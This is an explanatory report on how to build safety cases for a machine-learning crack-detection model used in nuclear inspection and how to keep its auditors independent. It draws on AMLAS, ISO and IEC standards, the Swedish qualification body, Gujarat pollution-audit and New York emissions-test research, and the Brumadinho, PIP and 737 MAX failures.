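AMLAS, a University of York method described by Hawkins and colleagues, sets out how to build a safety case for a machine-learning model. It is mainly for models trained by supervised learning and then frozen, which suits crack detection. Its six stages cover the scope of the case, the safety requirements, the data, the training, the verification of the trained model and its deployment. At the end of each stage, the developer fills in a template for part of the argument with details of the actual system.

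The requirements stage takes the most thought because the developer has to translate what the plant needs into something measurable in the model's output. For example, the York guidance requires a car to identify pedestrians near a crossing in their correct position. The model must therefore draw a box around each pedestrian that is at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that would contain them.

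A crack-detection model needs a similar translation, and it is easy to get wrong. "Mark every crack at least 5 mm deep" might become "give a score of 0.6 or more somewhere within 10 mm of the crack". A model could meet this rule by marking only one shallow end of a long crack, and an analyst who looked only there might mistake the crack for a harmless scratch. A better rule would require a mark near the deepest point.

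Here is a simplified safety case on the AMLAS pattern, with invented details:

- Claim: at Plant A, analysts can safely rely on version 4 of the model to screen recordings for cracks at least 5 mm deep.
  - Assumption: 5 mm is the right detection target.
  - Argument: if the model misses no more than 10 percent of such cracks, the total risk stays below the plant's limit.
  - Development claim: the model finds at least 90 percent of these cracks.
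    - Argument: it found 29 out of 29 in a blind trial, which supports this figure with 95 percent confidence if the trial cracks resemble those at the plant.
    - Evidence: the trial report, the data record, and a comparison of echoes from the mock-ups with echoes from real cracks.
  - Deployment claim: the plant runs the same model on the same kind of recording.
    - Argument: the software rejects unsuitable recordings, and analysts read those in full.
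    - Evidence: matching checksums, and tests with recordings from the wrong probe.

The full method would divide the development claim further, with separate arguments for the requirements, the data and the training.

An auditor should spend more time on the arguments than on the evidence. Even a flawless trial report supports the development claim only if the trial cracks resemble the plant's. The argument under the top claim also assumes that the model has an independent 90 percent chance of finding each crack at every inspection. If the plant's risk calculation relies on a second inspection and the model misses the same cracks again, the risk could exceed the limit.

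In AMLAS, the safety case for the model assumes that the plant's safety requirements, including the target, are right. The evidence for this belongs in the safety case for the whole system. This division is sensible because the model's developers know little about crack growth. But if cracks grow twice as fast as the plant's engineers expect, the plant could be unsafe even if every claim about the model is true. Someone has to check that both safety cases exist and use the same target.

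Hawkins and colleagues would also let other safeguards reduce the demands on the model, as long as the case accounts for human weaknesses such as trusting automation too much. In the example, the plant couldn't claim that its analysts catch some of the cracks the model misses, because when the model is used for screening, they look only at the areas it marks.

### Does a safety case invite confirmation bias?

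People who set out to prove that something is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, has criticised safety cases for this reason. She argues that engineers find more dangers when their task is to show how a system could cause an accident. She also argues that there is little evidence that safety cases make systems safer.

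The best-known example of a failed safety case involves the Nimrod, a British military aircraft that caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case could have revealed the fire hazard, but that the people who prepared the actual one had assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. Their work became a paperwork exercise that left many hazards unresolved, and the independent adviser failed to challenge it.

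A crack-detection model could acquire a similar reputation after a few uneventful outages. ENIQ's technical justification also has the bias built into its definition, since its stated purpose is to present arguments and evidence that support the proposition. ENIQ forbids vendors to hide or play down weaknesses, but vendors can only declare the weaknesses they have looked for.

Defenders of safety cases point out that the Haddon-Cave review proposed improving them rather than abolishing them. It recommended shorter ones that the operator's own staff could understand, and suggested calling them "risk cases" to direct attention to the dangers. Other defenders point out that engineers who only follow a checklist also assume that the result will be safe, and that their reasoning is harder to attack because nobody has written it down. Assurance researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby want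 developers to record possible objections to each claim, and to show how they answered them or why they accept the remaining doubt.

*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), a later account of AMLAS, acknowledges that reusing an argument where it doesn't fit can have dangerous results. It presents explicit templates as a way to limit this danger, because they show which parts the developer must fill in for each system. Templates help prevent careless copying, but they do less to stop a developer from filling in every blank with the most favourable evidence available.

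Leveson's criticism seems right about how people behave, but it is a better argument for changing how auditors read safety cases than for abandoning them. An auditor can write down the opposite claim, that the model will miss a dangerous crack at this plant, and spend a few days trying to prove it. In the example, the auditor would look for cracks unlike the 29 in the trial and for recordings that the software's checks fail to catch. Blind trials also give nuclear inspection some protection that the Nimrod lacked, because a favourably written safety case cannot change a missed crack into a hit.

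### Mock cases for regulators

Nuclear regulators have begun to try out these arguments on invented or unfinished systems. The example closest to crack detection is in ONR's report on a project that ended in March 2026. Rolls-Royce Submarines and the company building the Hinkley Point C power station proposed a system for reading X-ray images of welds. One model would separate images with defects from those without, and a second would identify which defects need action. A radiographer would check only a sample of the results.

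The participants built a mock assurance case on three claims: that the requirements are sufficiently defined, that the system initially meets them, and that it continues to do so. The developers aim to detect 90 percent of the defects that need action, with 95 percent confidence, which ONR describes as the current industry standard. If two models run in sequence, each would need to get about 95 percent right, assuming their errors are unrelated, because 0.95 × 0.95 is about 0.90.

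An auditor would worry that the developers train and test the models only on images of defects, so the tests can't measure how often the system would reject a sound weld. The sample checks are also a weak safeguard. If the system wrongly cleared 10 images out of 10,000 and the radiographer reviewed 5 percent of the cleared images, the radiographer would have a 60 percent chance of seeing none of the 10.

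ONR found no fundamental reason the proposals would be incompatible with British regulation, though it stresses that this is not a formal regulatory position. It also cites research it commissioned, published in April 2026, that found no suitable way yet to assure AI whose failure would have significant consequences. However, ONR now sees signs that designing the whole system suitably could make an adequate case possible in some applications. For a weld inspection, that would mean relying on other safeguards as well as the model.

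The OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA) ran an exercise called RegLab with regulators from countries including Canada, France, Japan, Britain and the United States. It concerned software that monitors a plant's operating data for anomalies, rather than inspection. Participants wrote a mock case covering safety, security, safeguards and environmental protection, then examined it over two workshops, according to Nuclear News' *OECD NEA project gets ahead of AI use in nuclear industry* (2026). About 30 people attended the Toronto workshop in October 2025, according to NEA's *AI in nuclear operations*.

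NEA's *International RegLab Project reports on AI use in nuclear power plant operations* summarises the results, published in 2026. The participants wanted AI systems to give reasons that people can measure and audit, but concluded that explanations alone are not enough where the safety stakes are high. They also wanted independent layers of protection, so that no single failure leads to harm. Nuclear News reports that one suggestion was to check the AI's output against fixed rules or a physical model, much like the echo-strength rule for cracks. Participants also suggested independent verification of the data and tight limits to keep a system within the conditions it was trained on.

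This agreement helps vendors anticipate what regulators will ask. It does not show that a safety case for a real model would succeed, because the exercise used a hypothetical one and its report concluded that technical justification remains a challenge. The participants recommended working groups to develop guidance on testing AI and managing residual risk.

A second RegLab exercise followed in May 2026. NEA's *AI and nuclear safety in focus during RegLab Deep Dive Workshop in Korea* (2026) reports that about 40 people from eight countries considered AI agents that plan maintenance with and without human supervision. The findings are to appear in a public report.

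### The state of the standards

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must work correctly to prevent harm, such as a system that shuts down a reactor. Its established standards predate modern machine learning. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, was a first attempt to connect functional safety with machine learning. It covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and the use of AI to develop safety functions.

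TR 5469 is a technical report and sets no requirements, so a vendor can't meaningfully claim to comply with it. It also fits crack detection rather loosely, because a model that analyzes recordings during an outage doesn't control or shut down anything. Its mistakes can still be as serious as those of a model that does. An auditor can use the report as a source of questions about risks and methods.

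The ISO/IEC TS 22440 technical specifications are meant to go further. Part 1 contains requirements for use alongside the existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from DIN, the German standards body. ISO/IEC's *New Work Item Proposal* describes part 2 as guidance. Part 3 contains examples and was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026, according to the entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*. If a vendor claims to follow TS 22440, the auditor should ask which part and which draft, since requirements can change before publication.

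American regulators don't seem inclined to wait for such standards. Dennis (2025) reports in a set of NRC slides, *AI Regulatory Gap Analysis Working Group*, that existing AI standards from professional societies do not readily fill the gaps the agency has identified. An NRC working group considered nine ways to provide guidance on AI, and relying on consensus standards was among the four it liked least. It preferred the agency's own documents, ranging from a desk guide for staff to a general regulatory guide on AI.

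## What rules keep the auditor independent?

An auditor who finds a hole in a safety case must also be willing to fail the model, while the vendor waits for a sale and the plant waits to restart. Rules on independence make that easier. They cover four different things:

- Independence from the developer: the auditor didn't build the model and earns nothing from its sale.
- Independence from the client: the auditor can fail the model without losing income it depends on.
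- Independence from the people whose work it checks: the auditor isn't judging its own earlier work, or that of a close colleague or future employer.
- Independence of evidence: the auditor holds test data that nobody else has seen.

An auditor can be independent in some ways and not in others. When the owner of Shearon Harris paid EPRI to review old recordings, EPRI was independent of the analysts but not of the owner. A professor who has no ties to anyone but reads only the vendor's test report lacks independent evidence and could approve a bad model in good faith.

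Independence also differs from impartiality, which means being objective about the result. An auditor may be fair despite ties to the vendor, or prejudiced without any. But outsiders can check who owns a company far more easily than whether its staff are fair, which is probably why the standards cover ownership at such length.

### The standard for inspection bodies

ISO/IEC 17020 is the international standard for organisations that examine things and report whether they meet requirements. The third edition, ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2026), sorts these organisations into type A, which are independent of the parties involved, and type non-A, which are not. Both types must be equally impartial.

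NATA's *ISO/IEC 17020:2026 Gap Analysis* (2026), a guide from Australia's accreditation authority, sets out the conditions for a type A inspection body. The body can't design, make, supply, install, buy, own, use or maintain the items it inspects, or similar items that compete with them. It also can't be part of a company that does. It may share owners, directors or senior managers with such a company only if they can't influence the outcome of an inspection. It can't have a contract that gives such a company control over it.

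The wording about competing items would bar a company that sells one crack-detection model from being a type A auditor of a rival's, since it would gain if the rival failed. By that standard, EPRI, which helped develop a model, should not judge that model or its competitors in its American programme.

The rules for type non-A are much looser. The organisation must separate inspection from its other work, and the same person can't normally both design an item and inspect it. A colleague of the developer could therefore audit the model.

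The previous edition had three types of inspection body: A, B for in-house bodies, and C for the rest. ISO (2026) presents the change to two types as a simplification that reduces ambiguity, but it also looks like a relaxation for in-house bodies. The old type B rules barred their staff from designing or maintaining the items they inspected, whereas the new non-A rules follow the old type C rules. The 2025 draft in CEN's *FprEN ISO/IEC 17020* (2026) had an annex on extra requirements for in-house bodies, but the published standard does not. Anyone writing a scheme for auditing models would have to add those requirements.

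Inspection bodies have three years to move to the new edition, according to *ISO/IEC 17020 Transition*, a page from UKAS, Britain's accreditation body. So until 2029, a buyer may still meet auditors with type B or C accreditation, neither of which means full independence.

#### Pay

Under ISO/IEC 17020, an inspection body can't pay its staff in a way that influences results. Aviation has a stricter rule for outside organisations that take on certification and oversight tasks. EASA's *Essential requirements for Qualified Entities* (2024) also prohibits tying their staff's pay to the number of investigations, since someone paid per investigation has a reason to hurry and to please clients who bring more work.

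These rules cover the pay of individuals, but a salaried examiner with no bonus can still work for a company that would be in trouble if its largest client left. *Decision No 768/2008/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008), a template for EU product laws, is broader and requires assessment bodies to be free from all pressures, particularly financial ones, that might influence their judgement. The aim is right, but the requirement is hard to enforce because a client rarely needs to put such pressure in writing.

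### ENIQ's three types of qualification body

In European nuclear inspection, the more specific guidance is ENIQ's Recommended Practice 7, from 2018. It gives minimum criteria for a qualification body that wants recognition as impartial, competent, reliable and independent of operational pressures. ENIQ describes three types in its 2026 methodology:

- Type 1 is an independent third-party organisation.
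- Type 2 is an independent part of the plant operator's own organisation, set up permanently or for the long term.
- Type 3 is a panel set up for one qualification.

ENIQ expects type 3 panels, which are temporary, to be less formal, and much of Recommended Practice 7 is written for permanent bodies. A weakness of temporary panels is that their members return to their ordinary jobs afterwards, perhaps alongside the people they have just examined.

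The plant operator decides whether the qualification body must be separate from the plant. If the law requires the qualification, the operator and the regulator decide this together. A type 2 body needs a quality system that guarantees its independence from commercial and operational considerations. The qualification level can determine how independent the body must be and, according to ENIQ, how much technical expertise its members need.

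For components outside the nuclear part of a plant, ENIQ (2025) considers it an advantage that the body can be part of the operator's organisation, "retaining control at the plant level". That is reasonable for a pump whose failure would mainly cost the operator money. For a reactor head, whose failure could harm people outside the plant, the operator's control over the auditor is what independence is meant to prevent.

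ENIQ may be inclined to leave such choices to operators because operators run it. In 2010 it described itself as driven by the nuclear utilities, and ten of the eleven voting members of its steering committee came from power companies. These companies know the work well, and their role doesn't make the guidance wrong. But a regulator should treat the guidance as a proposal from the industry about how independent its own auditors need to be.

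Advising clients can also compromise an auditor's independence. SQC is not allowed to suggest remedies after a failed trial, because it would later have to judge its own advice. ENIQ, however, allows a qualification body to advise on the actual inspections after it has issued the certificate. A body that suggests a lower threshold would also be judging its own advice if the vendor then submitted the new version for approval. The EU template specifically names consultancy as an activity that can conflict with an assessor's independence, and a qualification body for models would do well to avoid it.

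### More danger, more distance

IEC 61508, the main international standard for functional safety, requires the assessor to be more independent when a failure could cause more harm. Its minimum requirements for most stages of a system's life are as follows.

| Possible consequence | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor injury | An independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | An independent person or department |
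| Several deaths | An independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | An independent organisation |

Where the table gives two options, the more independent assessor is the better choice if the design or technology is new, the system is complex, or the developers have little experience with similar designs. A similar scale applies to the design of the safety system itself, from safety integrity level 1, the least demanding, to level 4.

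A model that reads recordings during an outage doesn't perform a safety function as the standard defines it, so it has no safety integrity level. The scale is still a useful comparison. A missed crack in a reactor head could plausibly lead to several deaths, and a neural network is complex and new to this work, so the comparison suggests that an independent organisation should do the audit.

An assessment can be called independent even when the developers' own company carries it out. IEC 61508 allows a large company to use an internal organisation whose management and resources are separate from the developers'. ISO/IEC 17020 would not accept that organisation as type A, because it belongs to the same legal entity as the developers or shares an owner that has an interest in the result. When a vendor claims "independent assessment", the auditor's client should ask which standard the vendor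 means.

A vendor may also offer a certificate for its AI management system, meaning its policies and routines for developing AI responsibly. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for such systems, and ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets the requirements for the bodies that audit and certify them. ISO/IEC 42006 builds on the general standard for management-system certifiers, which forbids them to sell consultancy on management systems, and adds requirements on auditors' knowledge of AI and the time they spend on an audit. The certificate covers how the company works, and a well-run company can still produce a model that misses cracks. ISO/IEC 42006 does not require auditors to run a blind trial.

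### How independent is the Swedish body?

Swedish law requires the qualification body to have an independent and impartial position, but section 11 contains no standard for judging this. The body's independence depends largely on the arrangements among the body, its clients and the regulator.

SQC is clearly separate from the developers of the Ringhals model, but it has a closer relationship with the plants. The three operators wrote the qualification scheme and normally order the work. Vattenfall controls two of the three, so SQC has very few possible customers among Swedish plants.

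The scheme names no qualification body other than SQC, and the regulator would have to approve a new one. An operator that dislikes a strict verdict therefore can't simply switch to a more lenient body, but SQC can't easily replace a client either.

The scheme of the Swedish nuclear power companies does not name the owners of SQC, a limited company. SQC's process description is on Vattenfall's website, which suggests a close working relationship but doesn't establish ownership. Under Swedish law anyone may see a limited company's share register, so another plant considering the model could find out who owns SQC by asking SQC to see the register.

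SQC's ownership would affect how it should be classified. If the operators own it, it could meet the type A rules only if they could not influence its verdicts, and it would resemble a shared version of ENIQ's type 2. If somebody else owns it, it could be a true third party, though it would still depend on the operators' fees.

#### What the regulator can correct

The regulator's main power is to approve SQC and its technical instructions. This stops SQC from quietly relaxing its general rules to please a client, but it does less to prevent a lenient judgement in a single case, such as accepting a doubtful explanation for a missed flaw.

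Appeals to the regulator don't fill that gap, because in practice they protect candidates from an auditor that is too strict but hardly ever help the public when an auditor is too lenient. A vendor whose model fails has every reason to appeal. If a model passes when it shouldn't, the vendor and the plant are both content, and the people living nearby never see the evidence.

The reporting rules make a lenient decision harder to notice. SQC normally reports the results to the licensee that ordered the qualification and, under the scheme, is not responsible for reporting to anyone else. A regulator that wants to know how many attempts a model needed may have to ask. It would be better if SQC sent the regulator a short notice of every attempt, whether the model passed or failed.

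### Keeping the evidence secret

The Swedish scheme is at its most detailed when it protects the test data. Its main safeguards are these.

| Safeguard | What it guards against |
|---|---|
| SQC writes the flaw specifications for blind mock-ups and classifies them as secret | A vendor that trains its model or its analysts on the answers |
| Every SQC employee, permanent or temporary, signs an individual non-disclosure agreement | A leak by someone who leaves for a vendor or a plant |
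| Written rules state who may see which information | Staff who know the answers without needing to |
| Candidates and unauthorised staff can't take information off the premises, and special routines cover hard disks | Copied recordings that later turn up in a training set |
| SQC keeps a register of its blind mock-ups and of the open ones reported to it | A practice piece that returns as part of a blind trial |
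| Outside parties also sign non-disclosure agreements | A leak from a manufacturer or consultant |

Limiting the number of people who know the flaws in a mock-up can greatly reduce the risk of a leak. If each person has a 1 percent chance of letting something slip over the mock-up's life, the chance of at least one leak is about 5 percent with five people and 26 percent with 30.

Some people outside SQC must know where the flaws in a blind mock-up are, especially those who make it. Trueflaw, one of the developers of the Ringhals model, also produces artificial cracks for test pieces. An auditor should therefore ask who made the flaws in each blind mock-up and avoid any made by the model's developer. Even if nobody leaked the flaws' positions, the model may have learned to recognise cracks grown by the developer's method.

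The scheme could let SQC approve its own work on the open mock-ups. SQC approves the licensee's specification of the flaws in them, but if the licensee asks, SQC must also be able to write that specification and any technical justification the mock-ups need. Having different employees write and approve the specification would help.

Nearly all of these safeguards protect the independence of the evidence, and none makes SQC less dependent on its clients. Protecting the evidence first may be sensible, because an auditor under financial pressure will find it harder to excuse a miss recorded in a blind trial. At Ringhals, though, the evidence may have been less independent than the auditor, because EPRI supplied the mock-ups for a model it had helped develop.

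#### Access and publication

Secrecy about flaws is necessary, but it can also hide a poor audit. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates general-purpose AI and has tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI, publishes reports on its findings, so it can tell the public much more than SQC, which keeps its dossiers confidential. But METR needs the developer's consent to get access to an unreleased model, while SQC is backed by a regulator and can refuse a certificate that a plant needs by law. Bank examiners are in an even stronger position, because a bank can't choose its examiners or negotiate what they may see.

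### Can an outsider know enough?

Stricter rules on auditors' ties to developers leave fewer qualified people to choose from. ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspectors to understand how an item is made and used, which defects can occur and how much they matter. For a crack-detection model, that means knowing ultrasound, metallurgy and machine learning. Few people know both ultrasound and machine learning well, and many of those who do have worked for a developer or published with one.

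An independent auditor can still be useless without knowledge of both the inspection method and machine learning. A specialist in only one might approve a model that a specialist in the other would fail. For example, an ultrasonics specialist may not think to check whether neighbouring images of one crack ended up in both the training and test sets, and a machine-learning specialist may not realise that a different beam angle can make a familiar flaw unrecognisable.

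The obvious remedy is to pair an inspection specialist with a machine-learning specialist. They need to work together, especially when choosing the flaws for the trial, since each will recognise different kinds of difficult flaw. A qualification body that sees one model every few years can't keep a machine-learning specialist busy, but bodies in several countries could share one. If these bodies also worked for each other's clients, each would depend less on its own national operators.

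A body can also hire outside experts for a single audit. Under the 2025 draft of ISO/IEC 17020, CEN would not count them as subcontractors if they formally work under the body's own management system. They must then follow the body's rules on pay, impartiality and confidentiality. EASA's requirement that individuals declare they have no conflict of interest would be worth copying and extending to cover past employers, research partners and shares.

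Some auditors will use AI to make up for missing expertise, for instance to search a vendor's code for errors. NATA notes that the new edition of ISO/IEC 17020 explicitly requires inspection bodies that do this to ensure that the technology is suitable and to protect the data. Pasting a secret flaw list into a chatbot that another company hosts would fail the data protection requirement. Checking a model with another product from the same developer would be a poor test, since both may miss the same cracks.

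Independent evidence can replace some expertise. Reviewing a training process takes a specialist, but anyone competent in inspection can compare the flaws a model marks with a list of known flaws. The auditor therefore needs its scarcest experts mainly to design the trial and judge how far the results apply outside it.

If the only available expert has worked with the developer, excluding that person entirely may do more harm than good. The expert can explain the model, suggest where it is likely to fail and criticise the auditor's plan, provided everyone knows about the connection. Somebody else should choose the final set of flaws, keep the list and decide whether the model passes.

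## Does independence change what auditors report?

Nobody appears to have tested whether an independent auditor of a crack-detection model reaches a different verdict from one who depends on the developer or the plant. There have been too few such audits to compare, and the dossier of the best-known one, at Ringhals, is confidential.

General research on AI auditing doesn't fill the gap. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026), audited companies still pay for most third-party audits of algorithms. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) argued that this arrangement lowers the quality of AI audits, but its experimental evidence came from pollution audits. The best available evidence is therefore about factories, cars and dams, and applying it to reactor heads requires some care.

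### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Auditors had to renew their certificates every two years, could not audit a plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for a false report. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common kind, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were presumably reporting readings they had never taken.

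Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the system for about half of 473 plants, which they chose at random. The other plants kept the old system. The new one had four parts:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, so the plant could not look for a lenient one.
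- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, whatever the report said.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings on unannounced visits, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to plants under the old system. The researchers could then compare what auditors reported with what was coming out of the chimneys and drains. These figures follow from their estimates and cover all the pollutants together.

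| | Readings truly over the limit | Readings the auditors reported as over the limit | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old system | 44.3% | 15.5% | 28.8 points |
| New system | 38.5% | 33.1% | 5.4 points |

The new system therefore removed about 80 percent of the false passes. Under the old system, the reports on particulates (fine dust and soot) were especially inaccurate. Auditors reported 7 percent of plants as over the limit, when the true figure was 59 percent. They reported 73 percent of plants at between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but the engineers found only 19 percent in that range. Even some very clean plants got a reading just below the limit, probably because inventing a number was cheaper than taking a measurement.

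Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. Because the same firms did both sets of audits, the difference can't be explained by some auditors being more honest. This suggests that vetting auditors' character and qualifications, which takes up much of the effort in accreditation, may matter less than how auditors get work and whether anyone checks their reports.

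The factories responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, pollution at plants under the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Most of the improvement was in waste water, and nearly all of it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed, probably because honest audits changed what plants did only where they expected the regulator to act. Closure warnings and orders to cut off the power made up less than 10 percent of the regulator's actions when a plant was slightly over the limit, but over 70 percent when it exceeded the limit more than tenfold.

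#### Which part made the difference?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't separate the effect of central payment from that of the spot checks. Two comparisons suggest that checking mattered, though neither was randomised. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors working under the old system became more accurate soon after engineers rechecked one of their plants.

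Duflo and colleagues doubt that higher pay alone would have achieved much, since an auditor nobody checks can keep the extra money. They also think spot checks would be weak if plants could still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency would bring in business.

The experiment lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that the engineers might eventually have started colluding with the auditors. About three in ten plants in each group filed no audit in a typical year, although adjusting for this made little difference to the main results. India has since adopted part of the idea nationally. Its Environment Audit Rules of 2025 provide for random assignment of auditors, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. Law and Other Things' *The Environment Audit Rules, 2025* argues that the rules leave gaps in authority and transparency that could undermine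 the auditors' credibility.

### When inspectors compete for customers

If auditors are lenient because clients choose them, more choice should make them more lenient. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) tested this in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, using 28 million vehicle-emissions tests from 11,423 licensed facilities in New York State between 2007 and 2010. Most of the facilities were private garages, dealers and petrol stations. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages can't compete on price, but they can attract customers by passing cars that should fail, and then earn money from repairing those customers' cars for years. Owners whose cars failed were 11 percent less likely to return to the same garage the next year.

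Each additional rival within 0.2 miles raised a garage's pass rate by about 0.07 percentage points. Because only 7 percent of cars failed, this means each extra rival led the garage to pass about one in every 100 cars that should have failed. The first rival had roughly three times that effect.

The researchers inferred the cheating from pass rates rather than observing it, and because this was not an experiment, neighbourhoods with many garages might differ in other ways. But facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles, and so had no customers to lose, did not become more lenient when more garages were nearby. Nearby rivals also had no clear effect on the results of luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

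For crack detection, the most useful comparison is between cars whose test was easier to cheat and cars whose test was harder to cheat. Inspectors connected a computer to the car and read its stored fault codes. A mechanic could erase the codes beforehand, but this also reset several indicators that took a good deal of driving to recover. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could pass with two indicators still unset, and newer cars with only one. Each competing garage nearby raised the pass rate of the older cars by about 0.25 percentage points and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Garages had much the same reason to please both groups of owners, yet a fairly small tightening of the test removed nearly all the measurable effect of competition.

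These results also make Sweden's reliance on a single qualification body look more reasonable. In New York, new garages responded more strongly to nearby rivals than established ones did. If the Swedish regulator approves a second body, it would be wise to decide which body handles each qualification instead of letting operators choose.

The hope of other work can also influence an auditor. *Outsider Oversight* cites research in which financial auditors tended to produce worse audits when clients showed interest in buying other services from them later. This is another reason for a qualification body to refuse advisory work.

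### Three failures

Official findings on three well-known failures show what can follow from a bad approval, but not how often it happens, because audits that go well don't lead to inquiries.

In June and September 2018 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD declared that a mining-waste dam near Brumadinho in Brazil was stable. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019, killing about 270 people. Brazil's comptroller general (CGU) found that the declarations contained untrue information and had made official oversight harder, according to its *Nota Tecnica 2449 2024 pedido reconsideracao TUV SUD* (2024). CGU also fined the mine's owner, Vale, and Brasil de Fato reports that Brazil's Superior Court of Justice unanimously upheld the fine. CGU's *Parecer Conjur 377 2022 TUV SUD* (2022) quotes prosecutors' allegation that staff of both companies hid the dam's critical condition. The criminal case was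 still open in June 2026, when three TÜV SÜD engineers were asking the court to end it, according to Costa's *Brumadinho* (2026). Much of the dispute concerns the dam's safety factor, its strength divided by the load on it, which was 1.09 in one important calculation. Vale argued that no rule required 1.3 or any other minimum, and that experts who knew the figure had not been alarmed, according to CGU's *Parecer Conjur 404 2022 reconsideracao Vale* (2022). TÜV SÜD maintains that its declarations met the legal requirements of the time. It is contesting a claim in Munich by about 1,500 people for some €600 million in damages, according to *Brumadinho-Dammbruch*, a press release from ECCHR, which campaigns on the case.

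The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone instead of the gel in its approved design, and several hundred thousand women received its implants. PIP had chosen and paid its certifier, TÜV Rheinland (a separate company from TÜV SÜD). The EU's Court of Justice recorded in a 2017 judgment that TÜV Rheinland had visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, always by appointment, and had never examined its business records or ordered a check of the implants. French health inspectors discovered the substitution in 2010, and French courts convicted PIP's founder of fraud. TÜV Rheinland says that PIP deceived it too, and that its job was to assess the quality system and the design file, not to test implants. The EU court largely agreed on the second point, holding that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits or test devices, but had to act on any sign that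 something was wrong. National courts have disagreed about whether TÜV Rheinland did enough. Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim in 2017, while an appeal court in Paris found the certifier negligent in 2021. No court has found that TÜV Rheinland took part in the fraud.

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after flight-control software acted on a false sensor reading and repeatedly pushed the nose down. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had delegated many certification checks to Boeing employees, who acted for the FAA while Boeing paid them. In 2021 the transportation department's inspector general found that weaknesses in certification and delegation had hindered the FAA's oversight, and that FAA engineers had not fully understood the software. A 2020 report by the majority staff of a House of Representatives committee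 describes delegated employees who knew that a test pilot had reacted too slowly to the software in a simulator, with a result the pilot called catastrophic, but did not tell the FAA. It also cites a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of the delegated employees who replied had perceived possible undue pressure. Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about the software, but a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud. It remains disputed whether delegation itself was to blame. An expert committee appointed by the transportation department concluded in 2020 that the system was effective and that the FAA should improve rather than abandon it.

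Of the three cases, only Brumadinho comes close to being one of auditors giving in to whoever paid them, and the motives there are still before the courts. A certifier paid by the French state could also have missed PIP's fraud if it had announced its visits and read only the files. An FAA engineer with incomplete documents could have approved the 737 MAX in good faith. In both cases the people giving approval lacked evidence of their own, and changing who paid them would not have given them any.

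### How far does this carry over to crack detection?

A crack-detection trial should produce less distortion, mainly because somebody knows the right answer. At Brumadinho nobody could look up whether the dam would hold. Robertson, de Melo and colleagues (2019) investigated the collapse for Vale's lawyers in *Report of the Expert Panel on the Technical Causes of the Failure*. According to AGU (2020), their panel found that none of the monitoring methods had detected significant changes beforehand. The dam had been settling by up to 30 mm a year, but engineers expected that. A lenient judgement of such a dam may look exactly like an honest one until the dam fails. Factory emissions are easier to measure, but they vary from day to day, so a low reading last month may have been genuine.

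If a model misses a known crack in a blind trial, an auditor who wants to pass the model has to falsify the record or find a reason to ignore the miss. This makes a blind trial more like New York's tests of newer cars than its tests of older ones.

A known answer protects much less against false reports if only the auditor knows it. Emissions in Gujarat were measurable all along, but false reports continued because nobody repeated the measurements. In Sweden, SQC keeps the list of flaws and also judges the result, so few people could notice a lenient decision.

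#### Leniency in the choice of flaws

An auditor can also be lenient before the trial begins, without falsifying anything, by choosing easier test flaws. Suppose a model finds 98 percent of ordinary cracks but only 60 percent of cracks beside weld repairs. If all ten test flaws are ordinary cracks, the model has an 82 percent chance of finding them all. If five are ordinary and five are beside weld repairs, the chance is 7 percent. Both sets meet the Swedish minimum of ten flaws, and an auditor could defend either one. The first might look more reasonable, because most cracks at the plant are ordinary.

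A similar problem has come up in AI auditing. *Outsider Oversight* describes an audit of Pymetrics, a hiring-software company, which helped decide what questions the auditors would ask. The auditors' answers could be accurate and still leave out whatever the company preferred not to ask about.

The auditor can also be lenient after the trial, by deciding that a missed crack was smaller than the detection target or that the mock-up was faulty at that point. Such decisions are sometimes correct. To limit leniency, the auditor should determine the size of every flaw and set the rules for excluding one before anybody sees the model's output, and should report every exclusion to the regulator.

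#### What a regulator could borrow

Sweden can't assign auditors at random while it has only one, but it could choose the flaws at random. SQC might prepare a pool of 60 suitable flaws, sorted by type, and the regulator could draw a fixed number from each type for each trial. Neither SQC nor the vendor could then steer the trial towards the model's strengths, provided the pool was fair. Mock-ups are expensive, so SQC would have to build up the pool over several qualifications.

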